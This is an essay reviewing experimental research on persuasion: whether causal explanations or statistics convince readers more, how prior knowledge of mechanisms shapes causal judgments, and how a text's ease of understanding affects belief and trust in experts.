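Persuasion researchers usually give each reader one version of a text and then ask how strongly the reader believes its claim. The psychologists Morgan Slusher and Craig Anderson used this method in 1996 to study the mistaken belief that people can catch AIDS through casual contact. *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* (Hoeken, 2001) quotes from both of their versions. The causal version explained that the virus is not concentrated in saliva, is absent from sweat and can infect another person only in high concentration. The statistical version described a study of more than 100 people who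 had lived with an infected relative without the family knowing about the infection. None had caught the virus.

Tobin and Weary (2008), in *The Effects of Causal Uncertainty, Causal Importance, and Initial Attitude on Attention*, report that readers who received the causal argument, alone or with the statistics, changed their beliefs more than those who received only the statistics. Tobin and Raymundo (2009), in *Persuasion by Causal Arguments*, add that the causal arguments worked by giving readers explanations they had lacked. People who started out believing the opposite discounted the statistics but not the causal arguments.

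This is the most favorable result for explanation in the persuasion experiments, but the causal text differed from the stories that Kuhn calls pseudoevidence. Anyone could imagine a story about a teenager admiring a man in an advertisement, but the causal text reported how much virus saliva contains, which someone had to measure. Readers were therefore comparing two reports of research, one about how infection works and the other about how often it happened.

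The statistic was also weaker evidence than it sounds. If living with an infected relative carried a 3% risk, a study of 100 people would still find no infections about one time in twenty, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A frightened reader could reasonably want more reassurance than that, and the facts about saliva and sweat provide some, so readers may have been right to give the causal text more weight. The more persuasive text also left them with more accurate beliefs, because Slusher and Anderson had chosen a true claim. The comparison doesn't show whether readers would have resisted an equally technical explanation for a false one.

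Hoeken found the opposite order. He gave 324 people a made-up newspaper article in which the mayor of Doetinchem, a Dutch town, argued that a new cultural centre would make a profit within four years. One version cited the success of a centre in Groningen, a much larger university city in another part of the country. Another cited a study of 27 centres across the Netherlands, which on average made a profit within four years. The third gave three reasons why people would come: residents of nearby towns already travelled a long way for films and plays, a popular cinema nearby had burnt down, and the town's number of well-off, educated residents was growing. Each argument was 75 words long, and readers found all three equally vivid.

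| | One city's example | Statistics | Causal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim (1 to 7) | 3.67 | 4.17 | 3.62 |
| Rated quality of the argument (1 to 7) | 3.00 | 3.95 | 3.91 |
| Correlation between belief and rated quality | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

Readers given the statistics believed the claim most, but only by half a point, and their belief was still barely above the middle of the scale. Readers given the causal reasons rated the argument as highly as those given the statistics, yet believed the claim no more than readers given only the Groningen example. Hoeken suggests that they may have noticed the argument's merits only when rating it, after they had stated their belief, or that people may think of causal arguments as convincing without being convinced by them.

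A simpler reason may be the source of each argument. The statistics came from an independent association of municipalities, and the causal reasons came from a mayor who wanted the centre. Hoeken replies that readers who distrusted the mayor would also have given his argument a lower rating. That doesn't follow, because readers could find all three of his reasons sensible and still suspect that he had left out reasons why the centre would lose money. A mayor who wanted the centre could have found three good reasons whether or not it would make a profit, so hearing them should not change anyone's mind much. His reasons were also about visitor numbers and didn't indicate how long a profit would take, while the statistics matched the claim exactly.

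Hoeken himself warns against drawing general conclusions from one topic and one example of each argument. A follow-up, *The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* (2002), dealt with this by using 20 claims. The participants were 160 rail passengers, who rated how likely each claim was on a scale from 1 to 5. One claim was that relaxation rooms in offices sharply reduce sick leave. Passengers read it with one of four kinds of support or with none:

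- **Anecdotal**: an office worker has not called in sick since he started using the relaxation room.
- **Statistical**: a large study found 24% less sick leave at companies with such facilities.
- **Causal**: an hour's relaxation a day lowers pressure and stress, which makes employees healthier.
- **Expert**: a professor says in his book that relaxation rooms reduce sick leave.

Anecdotes were less persuasive than statistics, causal arguments or an expert's opinion. Statistics were slightly more persuasive than causal arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant when analysed by participant (p = .09) or across claims (p = .23). The expert, who only repeated the claim, was about as persuasive as either.

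This experiment comes closer than the AIDS experiment to testing pseudoevidence, because anyone could have invented the causal argument about relaxation rooms. The tie is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since a large study would normally deserve more weight than two plausible steps from relaxation to health. But the text did not say who ran the study, and companies that can afford relaxation rooms may also look after their staff in other ways. Passengers who noticed either problem had good reason to discount the figure, but the likelihood ratings don't distinguish them from passengers who found the causal argument as convincing as the figure.

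Tobin and Weary avoided the problem of different sources by attributing every text to the same social scientist. The topic was whether Ohio should legalise casinos. The causal argument that casinos would attract poor customers was that gambling offers them a chance of riches. The statistical argument was that low-income people make up about 78% of the crowd at the slot machines. In a pilot study, 56 participants rated the two kinds of argument as about equally strong. In the main experiment, with 299 participants, the kind of argument had no overall effect on attitudes to casinos.

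The seriousness of the harms described mattered only in combination with other factors. Students who supported casinos, doubted their own grasp of why things happen and cared about understanding it were more persuaded by causal arguments that described serious harms than by ones that described trivial harms. The analysis tested 31 terms (five variables and every combination of them), so one or two would probably look significant by chance. But the same pattern appeared among the same sort of student in a second experiment with casino supporters, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

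The second experiment kept the harms constant and changed only the quality of the explanations. The good version said that gamblers who run out of money may steal and turn to drugs. The poor one said that casinos give a town an image of corruption, which makes residents who see it that way more likely to steal. Readers in a pilot study noticed the difference, rating how well the author explained things at 5.00 out of 7 for the good version and 2.86 for the poor one. Yet the good version was more persuasive only to students who valued causal understanding but doubted their own. This may be a bigger problem for non-experts than any preference for stories over data, because readers who can spot a bad explanation when asked about it do not necessarily believe it less.

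The description of an author can change whether readers respond to the strength of his arguments. In Tobin and Raymundo's first experiment, 97 students read an expert's arguments against a longer spring break. The students responded to the strength of the arguments when he was introduced as good at pinpointing causes, but not when he was introduced as bad at it.

The most persuasive kind of support may also depend on where readers live. In *Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of evidence types and evidence quality*, Hornikx and Hoeken compared 600 people in France and the Netherlands. The relative persuasiveness of anecdotes, statistics, causal arguments and experts differed between the two countries, so a ranking based on Dutch rail passengers may not hold in France.

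### How far explanation wins

Some of the research behind Kuhn's phrase shows that people are interested in explanations, not that explanations convince them. She notes that people look for mechanisms when they test a causal theory and offer mechanisms when they defend one, but somebody can want to know why a drug works without thinking that the answer proves it does. Direct comparisons of explanation and data had mixed results. Explanation did better on the topic of AIDS and appealed most to Kuhn and Felton's younger participants. Data did better on the cultural centre and when students saw all eight arguments at once. Explanation did no better than data in the ratings of single arguments, the 20 Dutch claims or the casino texts.

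Of Kuhn's exceptions, context has the most direct support, though mostly from small experiments. It also affects how much the strength of the evidence matters. When Brem and Rips's students saw one argument at a time, only the randomised field study scored higher than both kinds of story. Even a single case of cause and effect occurring together scored higher than both when students saw all eight arguments. Stronger evidence may therefore not help much if readers have nothing to compare it with.

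The effect of age is harder to assess. Kuhn and Felton compared different people instead of following the same ones as they grew up, and the graduate students were older than the eighth graders but had also had more schooling and passed more selection. The effect of ability is hard to assess too. The able undergraduates in the 2000 paper preferred evidence, but the Northwestern students in the 1995 study were presumably able as well, and they preferred it only when they saw the arguments together.

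### Differences between the texts

Research on anecdotes suggests that all these comparisons could be skewed if one kind of evidence is better written than the other. Hoeken describes a review by James Baesler and Judee Burgoon of 19 experiments that compared anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive in 13 of them and statistics in only two. But the anecdotes were often longer, more vivid and easier to understand, and these differences apparently explain most of the earlier results. When Baesler and Burgoon made the two kinds of evidence equal in these respects, statistics were more persuasive.

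Stories and data can differ in the same ways. Smith's argument describes someone a teenager would like to resemble, while Jones's is one dry sentence that leaves the reader to work out why a fall in smoking supports the claim. The number of reasons may matter too. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes experiments by Zemla and colleagues in which people thought better of explanations with two causes than of those with one. The mayor of Doetinchem gave three reasons, while the statistical version cited one study. Zemla and colleagues also found that people's view of an explanation depended partly on how expert they thought its source was.

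Ease of reading is perhaps the hardest of these confounds to remove. A causal story runs in order from cause to effect, often through familiar motives. To follow an argument from covariation, a reader has to keep two groups in mind and see why the difference between them matters. If people believe what they find easy to understand, stories could be more persuasive for that reason alone. *The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* is unusual because it includes readers' ratings of how easy each argument was to understand. The four kinds did not differ reliably in ease, and causal arguments were no more persuasive than statistical ones. This fits the idea that stories owe some of their appeal to being easy, but it is only weak evidence, because the researchers did not vary the difficulty of the arguments. Testing the idea would require an easy and a difficult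 version of both the story and the data for every claim.

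## Experiments on how a known mechanism changes the weight given to data

People usually have some idea of how a cause might work before they see any data, and this affects how they interpret the data. A causal story therefore does not only compete with data, as it does in experiments that compare the two. Grotzer, in *Learning to Reason about Evidence and Explanations*, points out that the number of churches and the crime rate in the United States are highly correlated, yet hardly anyone concludes that churches cause crime. People more readily accept that growing up in certain neighbourhoods leads to crime, although the evidence she gives for that is also just a high correlation. They can imagine a mechanism for the second claim, a process by which the cause would bring about the effect.

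Lien and Cheng (2000) point out that covariation alone can't explain such judgments. If two possible causes covary equally with an effect and people accept only one, they must be using other knowledge. Some theorists go further and argue that nobody can tell genuine causes from spurious ones without knowing about mechanisms.

### What people ask when they look for a cause

In experiments reported in *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution* (Ahn, Kalish and colleagues, 1995), people preferred information about mechanisms to information about covariation. In one task, described in *Causal Attribution As Mechanism-Based Story Construction* (Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon, 1994), participants tried to explain an event, such as a traffic accident that Kim had the night before, and could ask anything they liked. A question about covariation would be whether Kim has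 more accidents than other people. According to *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017), participants usually asked about possible mechanisms instead, such as whether the driver was drunk or the car had a mechanical problem.

But people also rely on covariation when they ask these questions. They ask whether Kim was drunk, rather than what Kim ate for breakfast, because they already know that drunk drivers crash more often. The participants were also explaining a single accident. From Kim's driving record, they could infer that something about Kim mattered, but not what happened last night. Asking about mechanisms therefore suited this task, and the same people might have wanted statistics for a general claim, such as why children fail in school.

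A further experiment tested whether a mechanism convinces people only because it implies covariation. One group read statements such as "John does not know how to drive" and rated how strong a covariation with accidents each implied. A second group judged what caused John's accident. Some of them read the original statement, and others read that John was much more likely than other people to have accidents, a statement matched to the original for implied covariation using the first group's ratings. Those who read about the mechanism were much more inclined to blame the proposed cause. Johnson and Ahn conclude that a mechanism adds something beyond covariation. I agree, but being accident-prone is hardly a cause of an accident and only indicates that there is a cause to find, so participants had good reason to prefer the statement that named one.

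### The same data for believable and unbelievable causes

Fugelsang and Thompson, in *Belief-Based and Covariation-Based Cues Affect Causal Discounting*, had 72 participants judge a made-up cause alone and alongside a stronger or weaker one. People tend to discount a cause when a stronger one is available. How much the participants discounted it depended on both the data and how believable the causes were.

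In earlier experiments, the two psychologists had varied how believable a cause was and how strongly it covaried with its effect. A common measure of covariation is

ΔP = P(effect when the cause is present) − P(effect when the cause is absent).

Covariation can be measured by ΔP, the difference between how often an effect occurs with a possible cause and how often it occurs without it. If an illness clears up in 42% of people who take a drug and in 6% of people who do not, ΔP is 0.36. Johnson and Ahn report that covariation raised belief in a causal link more when a plausible mechanism connected the two events, as with severed brake lines and a car accident, than when none did, as with a flat tyre and a car that fails to start.

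A reader who follows Bayes' rule would show a similar pattern, so this result alone doesn't show that people treat data about unlikely causes unfairly. Data as strong as Jones's smoking figures should move a reader who trusts them from 50% to 80% confidence in the cause, but should move one who starts at 1% only to about 4%, even though both give the data the same weight. Near the top of the scale the pattern reverses, since a reader who starts at 95% has little room to move. Readers would be unfair if they used the mechanism twice, first to raise their starting belief and then to conclude that a study with the expected result must have been careful.

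People may not notice how much their prior beliefs affect their causal judgments. In the first of three later experiments, the same two psychologists gave 171 students stories about an unknown cause, such as a "Substance X" in asphalt that might be making a town's roads slippery. Half the students read about a mechanism, and the rest read about how the cause and effect had covaried in the past. They all then saw new data, with a ΔP of either 0.1 or 0.9. Across the three experiments, participants judged fairly accurately how much the new data had influenced them, but were less accurate about the influence of their prior beliefs. So someone who tries to set a belief aside and judge only by the data may wrongly think they have succeeded.

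Doubt may also change which data people look at. *Differences in the weighting and choice of evidence*, which describes four experiments, proposes that people who find a cause implausible think more about alternatives. People generally test a suspicion by looking at cases where the suspected cause is present, so someone who suspects Substance X will look at the roads that contain it. Someone who suspects a different cause has a reason to look at the roads without Substance X, which a proper comparison also needs. If the proposal is right, people may examine the data more thoroughly for a claim they doubt than for one that seems natural to them.

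### Koslowski's defence of using mechanisms

Kuhn and her colleagues concluded in 1988 that people are poor at handling evidence. Their participants often failed to distinguish evidence from theory, and they ignored or adjusted evidence that did not fit their beliefs. The psychologist Barbara Koslowski replied in 1996 that much of this behaviour makes scientific sense. In Grotzer's account of this argument, scientists never work without theory, so an experiment that asks people to judge data alone, in a situation with hardly any theory, tests something scientists don't do. Participants who bring in outside knowledge will then appear to confuse theory with evidence.

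Grotzer's example of a rash from sunscreen shows why knowledge of mechanisms is necessary. Suppose the sunscreen came out of a white bottle every time the rash appeared. Most people would ignore the bottle's colour despite the perfect correlation, because they know of no way it could affect skin. Without that kind of knowledge, they would have to test an endless list of covariates.

Koslowski also defended people who keep a theory despite evidence against it. Scientists use working hypotheses that don't fit all the data, because a hypothesis helps them organise the data and look for patterns. They often revise a theory rather than discard it. A participant in an experiment may likewise keep a theory only until they find a better one. Koslowski considered it less important whether people look for confirmation or disconfirmation than whether they consider plausible alternative explanations.

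Studies of scientists partly support her. Kevin Dunbar observed scientists in their laboratories and found that the experienced ones paid close attention to results that were inconsistent with a hypothesis, but usually changed parts of the hypothesis instead of abandoning it. Chinn and Brewer identified seven ways in which students respond to data that contradict their theories, from ignoring the data to changing the theory, and found historical examples of scientists doing each. But this shows only that these responses are common in science. Some of those scientists were presumably wrong to ignore the data, and Dunbar found that experienced scientists often threw away useful results.

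Kuhn's own findings give Koslowski better support. Kuhn's participants tended to treat anything that covaried with an effect as its cause, and once they had found one covariate, they rarely tested others. For example, someone who wears strong sunscreen only on long days in intense sun may blame it for a rash that the sun caused. To consider the sun as a cause, they have to know that strong sun can irritate skin. Knowing about mechanisms therefore helps people avoid reading too much into a correlation.

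A plausible mechanism can also lead people to stop looking for other explanations too early. Grotzer describes a finding by the College Board, an American educational organisation, that pupils who took algebra in eighth or ninth grade were more likely to go to college. The US secretary of education took this to mean that mathematics courses were the gateway to college. But able pupils, or pupils with ambitious parents, might be more likely both to take algebra early and to go to college. People can easily imagine how algebra would help, which probably made the correlation more convincing than it should have been. Koslowski is right that experimenters should not count every use of a mechanism as an error, but her defence of using mechanisms works best for people whose beliefs about them are mostly true.

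### What makes a hypothesis seem to explain a result

*Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power* (Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger, 2017) measured how people's existing beliefs and the features of a study together affect how well they think a hypothesis explains the results. In each of five online experiments, participants read four short reports of invented research. Two had hypotheses that other people had rated as highly credible, such as that taking anabolic steroids is associated with physical strength. The other two had implausible hypotheses, such as that eating pizza is associated with immunity to flu. Participants rated from −3 to 3 how far they agreed that the hypothesis explained the results.

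Each experiment also varied one other feature of the reports. The last two columns of the table give partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with one factor after excluding the variation explained by the others.

| Participants | Other feature that varied | Effect of credibility | Effect of the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | "Leads to" or "is associated with" | 0.30 | Not significant |
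| 208 | "Causes" or "is associated with" | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 207 | About 5 or about 10,000 people studied | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 203 | Weak or strong association, in percentages | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 208 | Weak or strong association, in pie charts | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Credibility affected ratings in every experiment. In the first, credible hypotheses averaged 1.14 and incredible ones 0.26. Colombo and colleagues describe credibility as a gatekeeper for the other factors. When the reports gave percentages, a strong association (42% against 6%, instead of 22% against 20%) raised the ratings of credible hypotheses but barely changed those of incredible ones. With pie charts, a strong association raised the ratings of both, and the strength of the association had a larger overall effect than credibility. Data that readers can take in at a glance may therefore influence them even when the hypothesis is incredible.

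The word "causes" raised ratings only for implausible hypotheses. This matters because newspapers often report surprising findings. The researchers in the invented reports had only compared people who ate pizza with people who did not, so changing the verb gave readers no new information about flu.

The size of the study mattered less to participants than it would to a statistician. Increasing it from about five people to about 10,000 raised the average rating from 0.21 to 0.73, while replacing an incredible hypothesis with a credible one raised it from −0.01 to 0.95. But participants were rating explanatory power, not truth, and a hypothesis can explain what happened to six people even if six people are too few to show that it is true. The low ratings for weak associations are also sensible, because a difference between 22% and 20% leaves little to explain.

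These experiments don't isolate the effect of knowing a mechanism, since people may find the steroid hypothesis credible because they know how steroids work, have heard about the research or have seen bodybuilders. The experiments used only two credible and two incredible hypotheses, so some of the difference may also come from the particular topics. In earlier work, Colombo and colleagues found that prior probabilities made no difference to such ratings when participants were given them as numbers. People apparently use their own sense of what is credible more readily than a figure they are given.

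### Spotting an explanation that contradicts itself

Judgments of logical consistency can be scored as right or wrong, unlike ratings of explanatory power. In *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2021) tested whether students could tell valid explanations from invalid ones, where "valid" means only that the explanation was consistent with the description before it. They used invented things with nonsense names so that students could not rely on prior knowledge. In one description, a Baje and a Yulo stick together if the Baje moves toward the Yulo. The valid mechanistic explanation was that a force binds and attracts them. For a similar event, the valid intentional explanation was that the two things like one another. In the invalid versions, the force repelled them, or they disliked one another and moved apart.

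The first experiment had 95 students and the second had 47, who also had to remember a short string of characters while they judged. Schoenherr and Thomson analysed the answers of 89 and 37 of them, leaving out those who did no better than guessing. The second experiment gave these results:

| Explanation | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, valid | 75.9% | 83.4% | 7.5 |
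| Mechanistic, invalid | 53.7% | 85.5% | 31.8 |
| Intentional, valid | 60.6% | 84.5% | 23.9 |
| Intentional, invalid | 74.0% | 85.0% | 11.0 |

Students accepted 75.9% of the valid mechanistic explanations and 46.3% of the invalid ones, compared with 60.6% and 26.0% for intentional explanations. Mentioning forces therefore made students more likely to accept an explanation whether or not it was consistent. It did not make them better at telling valid explanations from invalid ones, since the difference in acceptance was about 30 points for mechanistic explanations and 35 for intentional ones.

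The wording may partly explain this. The invalid mechanistic example described things "bound by a force" that repels them, so the contradiction came only at the end, while the invalid intentional one mentioned both dislike and moving apart. That could explain why students missed more of the invalid mechanistic explanations, but not why they rejected more of the valid intentional ones.

The first experiment showed the same pattern of overconfidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was again largest, at 31 points, for invalid mechanistic explanations. Schoenherr and Thomson infer that beliefs about explanations affect certainty separately from their effect on accuracy. The results of the second experiment hardly support this, because average confidence stayed between 83% and 86% throughout. Overconfidence was high where accuracy was low because confidence did not fall with accuracy.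 The students were still badly calibrated, since they were wrong about nearly half of the invalid mechanistic explanations and showed no sign of noticing that these were harder.

### When a mechanism is a sound guide

Non-experts often can't tell a true mechanism from an invented one, but it's easier if they knew about the mechanism before they heard the claim. Most drivers, for example, know what brakes do without being told by the person who blames the brakes for an accident. Because the same knowledge rules out some claims, such as that a flat tyre stopped an engine from starting, it gives real support to the claims it allows.

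The situation is different when people learn the mechanism along with the claim. Johnson and Ahn discuss a medical study in which covering warts with duct tape removed 85% of them, compared with 60% for freezing. They expect people to doubt this result until they hear the researchers' explanation that the tape irritates the skin, which provokes an immune response that clears the virus causing the wart. But readers who know no immunology have little reason to doubt the result just because they can't think of a mechanism, since that mostly reflects how few they know. They also have little reason to trust the result more after hearing the explanation, since such explanations are easy to invent. These readers should give the comparison between 85% and 60% more weight than the explanation, provided they trust the study.

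People can use everyday knowledge of mechanisms more safely to raise doubts about a causal claim than to settle them. For example, someone with no training in education research can suspect that ambitious parents make their children more likely both to take algebra and to go to college. A rival explanation like this only has to be possible to justify another check, but the original claim is correct only if the cause it proposes is real.

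Adding detail can also make an explanation seem more probable when it shouldn't. Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon had 31 of their 62 students rate from 1 to 7 how probable explanations of an event were. Explanations with one mechanism, such as that Kim is near-sighted and tends not to wear her glasses while driving, averaged 4.80. Adding a second, such as a slick road, raised the average to 5.22, although two things can never be more probable together than either is alone. Explanations that gave only covariation averaged 3.34 singly and 3.33 in pairs. The question was whether each explanation was "at least part" of the real one, so some students may have counted a pair as right if either half was. But then the covariation pairs should also have been rated higher than the single covariation explanations.

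Each added step makes a mechanism easier to picture but gives it another chance to be wrong. If each of the three steps in the duct-tape explanation had an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, the whole explanation would have about a 51% chance. Measuring each step separately would improve those odds. The texts about AIDS, for example, could cite how much virus saliva contains. A non-expert can ask whether anyone has made such measurements, but will usually have to trust someone else's answer.

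## Experiments on how easy a text is to understand

A causal explanation is often easier to follow than a report of data, which may include percentages, comparison groups and terms such as "statistically significant". Replacing one with the other therefore tends to change a text's comprehensibility, which is how easily a reader can follow it, whether or not it is true.

### Separating ease from the kind of support

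An experimenter could write an easy and a hard version of both the explanation and the data, which would give four texts for every claim. The following invented ratings show how convincing readers might find such texts on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Invented ratings | Easy | Hard | Difference due to ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Data | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Difference due to kind of support | 0.1 | 0.1 | |

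Ease accounts for 1.0 of the 1.1 gap between the easy explanation and the hard data, and the kind of support accounts for only 0.1. A researcher who tested only those two texts might wrongly conclude that people strongly prefer explanations. Another who tested only a technical explanation (4.2) and a simple statistic (5.1) would find a gap of 0.9 in favor of the statistic, even though readers had the same slight preference for explanations. Some of the conflicting results on stories and data could have arisen in this way.

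Comparing the four texts would also show whether ease of understanding matters more for explanations or for data. If the hard data scored 3.1 instead of 4.1, explanations would lead by 0.1 when both texts were easy and by 1.1 when both were hard. Real readers may well show a similar pattern, because they can often skip a technical term in an explanation and still follow it, but may miss a whole finding if they don't know what "relative risk" means.

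It would take less work to write one explanation and one report of data, ask readers how easy each was to understand, and adjust for their ratings statistically. This amounts to comparing readers who found the two texts equally easy. But the adjustment could remove some of the explanation's own effect, because an explanation may convince people partly by making a claim understandable. Someone who reads that the AIDS virus is absent from sweat can see why a handshake is safe, and may rate the text as easy for that reason.

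The ratings are also imprecise, so adjusting for them leaves part of the confound in place. Agreeing with a claim may also make the argument for it seem easier to understand. When the experimenter writes all four texts and randomly assigns readers to them, ease depends on the wording and not on the reader's opinion. Both kinds of support must then be written in equally difficult language, but an explanation can still give readers a better idea of why the claim might be true.

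No published experiment appears to clearly separate how easy a text is to understand from whether it offers a causal explanation or data. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) come closest in *The seduction of easiness*, an early study of the easiness effect. In two experiments, they varied the comprehensibility of scientific arguments and the "type of argument support". But they treat both as sources of "apparent easiness", and their summary of the results compares easy arguments with difficult ones without giving a separate effect for the type of support. That comparison cannot show whether readers would still favour one type of support if both were equally easy.

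Other experiments each cover one row of the table. Some compare easy and difficult versions of a causal explanation, and others compare easy and difficult summaries of research findings. They show whether ease of understanding matters for each kind of support, but their results can't be combined into one table because the claims, readers and questions were different.

### Easy and difficult versions of the same argument

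Scharrer and colleagues (2012) gave non-experts short texts arguing for invented causal claims about medical issues. The difficult versions contained many technical terms, which the easy versions replaced with familiar words. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgment and had less desire to consult an expert. Both versions dealt with the same complicated subject, so the easy wording had not made the claims easier to check.

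This pattern is called the easiness effect. Later experiments found that readers also consider easy texts or their authors more credible. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) lists studies that found the effect in medicine, climate policy, technology, social psychology and educational research. The participants included students, members of the public and professional practitioners. Some studies used invented texts and others used real ones, such as a 2017 study that compared articles from popular and expert magazines.

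*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* tested whether ease of understanding still matters when readers already have an opinion. The participants were 43 students who all blamed climate change mainly on humans. Each student read four texts of about 240 words, supposedly to help a friend with an essay. Each text named a different major cause and explained how it would warm the planet. Two of the causes were human and two were natural, with one easy and one difficult text for each type.

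Only the explanation of the mechanism came in an easy and a difficult version. The claim was always in plain language, which avoided a problem in an earlier experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael. They had varied the language of whole political proposals and found that simple wording made people more favourable to policies they liked and more hostile to policies they disliked. But this may have been because simple wording made it easier to tell which side a proposal was on.

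The students' average ratings, all from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| | Fits belief, easy | Fits belief, difficult | Contradicts belief, easy | Contradicts belief, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trust in one's own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
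| Desire to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

When the claim fitted the students' beliefs, the easy text was more persuasive by 0.8 to 1.5 points on each of the four measures, counting less desire for an expert as a sign of persuasion. In Hoeken's experiment on the cultural centre, which also used a scale from 1 to 7, statistics and causal reasons differed by only 0.55 points in how much readers believed the claim. The readers and topics were very different, but such a large effect of ease could easily hide or reverse a difference between explanation and data.

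When the claim contradicted the students' beliefs, making the text easier to understand made no significant difference on any measure. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler suggest that a text that conflicts with readers' beliefs reminds them how little they know, so easy wording no longer makes them confident. The ratings fit this explanation better than the idea that students dismissed such texts, because after reading them the students had little trust in their own judgment and a fairly strong desire for an expert.

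The evidence on agreement is weaker, however. Students' initial agreement happened to differ between the claims they would read in the easy and difficult versions, so the fairest comparison is the change in agreement. For claims that fitted their beliefs, agreement rose by 0.05 after an easy text and fell by 0.51 after a difficult one, a difference of 0.56. For claims that contradicted their beliefs, it rose by 0.53 after an easy text and by 0.07 after a difficult one, a difference of 0.46. By this measure, ease affected agreement almost as much when a claim contradicted students' beliefs as when it fitted them. The published analysis of the ratings before and after reading also found no significant evidence that the effect of ease on the change depended on belief.

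Prior belief did limit the effect of ease on credibility, trust in one's own judgment and the desire for an expert, although the students rated these only after reading. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler acknowledge that, with 43 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of ease when texts contradicted the students' beliefs. They did not test people who doubt that humans cause climate change, whose beliefs would fit the explanations based on the sun and the earth's orbit.

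The students also wrote to the friend to explain their verdicts. About half the letters appealed to what the student already knew or believed. About 36% of the letters on difficult texts mentioned how hard or easy the text was to understand, compared with about 10% of those on easy texts. Ease seems to have affected students without their seeing it as a reason for anything. They apparently expected a text to be clear and mentioned clarity mainly when it was missing.

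### Summaries of real research

The climate texts explained mechanisms, whereas Kerwer and colleagues (2021), in *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth*, studied how 166 participants read reports of research findings. The studies came from a journal of social and political psychology that publishes both a scientific abstract and a plain-language summary of each article. The plain-language summary explains, without technical vocabulary, why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found.

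Participants found the plain-language summaries easier to understand and more credible, and they also understood them more correctly when tested. They were more confident that they could make a decision based on these summaries. Kerwer and colleagues asked whether participants could decide without further information, such as the full article or a conversation with an expert, so this measure combined trust in one's own judgment with a low desire to consult someone. The researchers did not report whether participants agreed with the findings.

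So ease seems to matter for data as well as for explanations. But plain-language summaries are also usually longer, and they give more space to the reasoning behind a study and its practical use. A reader may find such a summary more credible because it gives the purpose of the study, even if it is no easier to read than the other kind. Scharrer's texts are better for isolating ease because they differed in their technical terms but not in their argument, while Kerwer's are closer to what the public reads.

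Readers who felt able to decide without more information were not necessarily less curious. Kerwer's participants were more interested in the full article after a plain-language summary than after an abstract. In the climate study, students who read an easy text that fitted their beliefs were less keen to gather more information and decide for themselves than those who read a difficult text (5.02 versus 5.63). People might want a full article because they enjoyed the summary, whereas the climate question was specifically about information for settling whether the claim was true.

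Salzmann and colleagues made two short animated videos about each of four studies that Kerwer had used, one based on the abstract and one on the plain-language summary. They showed one set or the other to 179 students, none of whom studied psychology. Students who watched the plain-language videos again found them easier to understand and more credible, and felt more able to evaluate the studies. But they were no more or less likely to say that they would look for the full paper, so the greater curiosity among Kerwer's readers may not generalize.

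*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025), the largest of the recent experiments, gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon. It measured their agreement, certainty and desire to consult an expert, and how they rated the author's expertise, integrity and benevolence. Less jargon led readers to see the author as more honest and well-meaning, but the experiment did not find the overconfidence or other harmful effects that earlier studies had reported.

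This result deserves a lot of weight because an experiment of that size would almost certainly detect effects like those in the climate study. It is not a direct contradiction, though, because Fick and colleagues were looking for a middle ground where authors could drop some jargon without making readers overconfident, so their versions may have differed less in difficulty than Scharrer's. In the pilot test for the climate study, the easy and difficult versions differed by 1.6 to 2.7 standard deviations in rated comprehensibility. Few editors have to choose between texts that far apart, so the easiness effect may be real but rather small for ordinary changes in wording.

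### Misjudged complexity or processing fluency

Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms for the effect. In the first, readers understand the text easily, wrongly infer that the subject is simple, and conclude that they know enough to judge the claim. The 2017 study of magazine articles similarly suggested that simplified texts may leave readers feeling that they have "a fairly complete picture", according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*.

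The other mechanism is processing fluency, the feeling that a mental task is easy. People tend to find easily processed information familiar and pleasant, and so believe it. They may also mistake this ease for knowledge of the topic. Fluency can affect a reader who has no view about how complicated immunology is.

Misjudged complexity explains readers' confidence better than their agreement. Believing that a subject is simple gives readers no reason to think a particular claim about it is true, but it should make them more confident in whatever verdict they reach, including that the claim is false. Fluency, by contrast, should make readers believe the easy text more. Both mechanisms could therefore be at work, with fluency affecting agreement and credibility, and misjudged complexity affecting readers' trust in their own judgment and their desire for an expert.

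An experimenter could separate the fluency and misjudged-complexity explanations by writing easy and difficult versions of an argument that contains an obvious flaw. If readers believed the easy version more, that would favour fluency. If they rejected the easy version more confidently, that would fit misjudged complexity, but the flaw might also be easier to see in plain language. Asking readers how complex they thought the subject was would help to decide between those last two possibilities.

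Researchers can also make a text easier or harder to read without changing the words, for example by changing the typeface. If this affects belief, fluency is a likely reason, since the typeface doesn't make the subject look simpler. Salzmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read scientific abstracts more slowly in a serif typeface, yet found them clearer and of higher scientific quality. This counts against the simplest version of fluency, in which faster reading always improves ratings. But fluency is a feeling of ease, and these readers did find the slower text clearer. They may also have associated serif type with serious journals.

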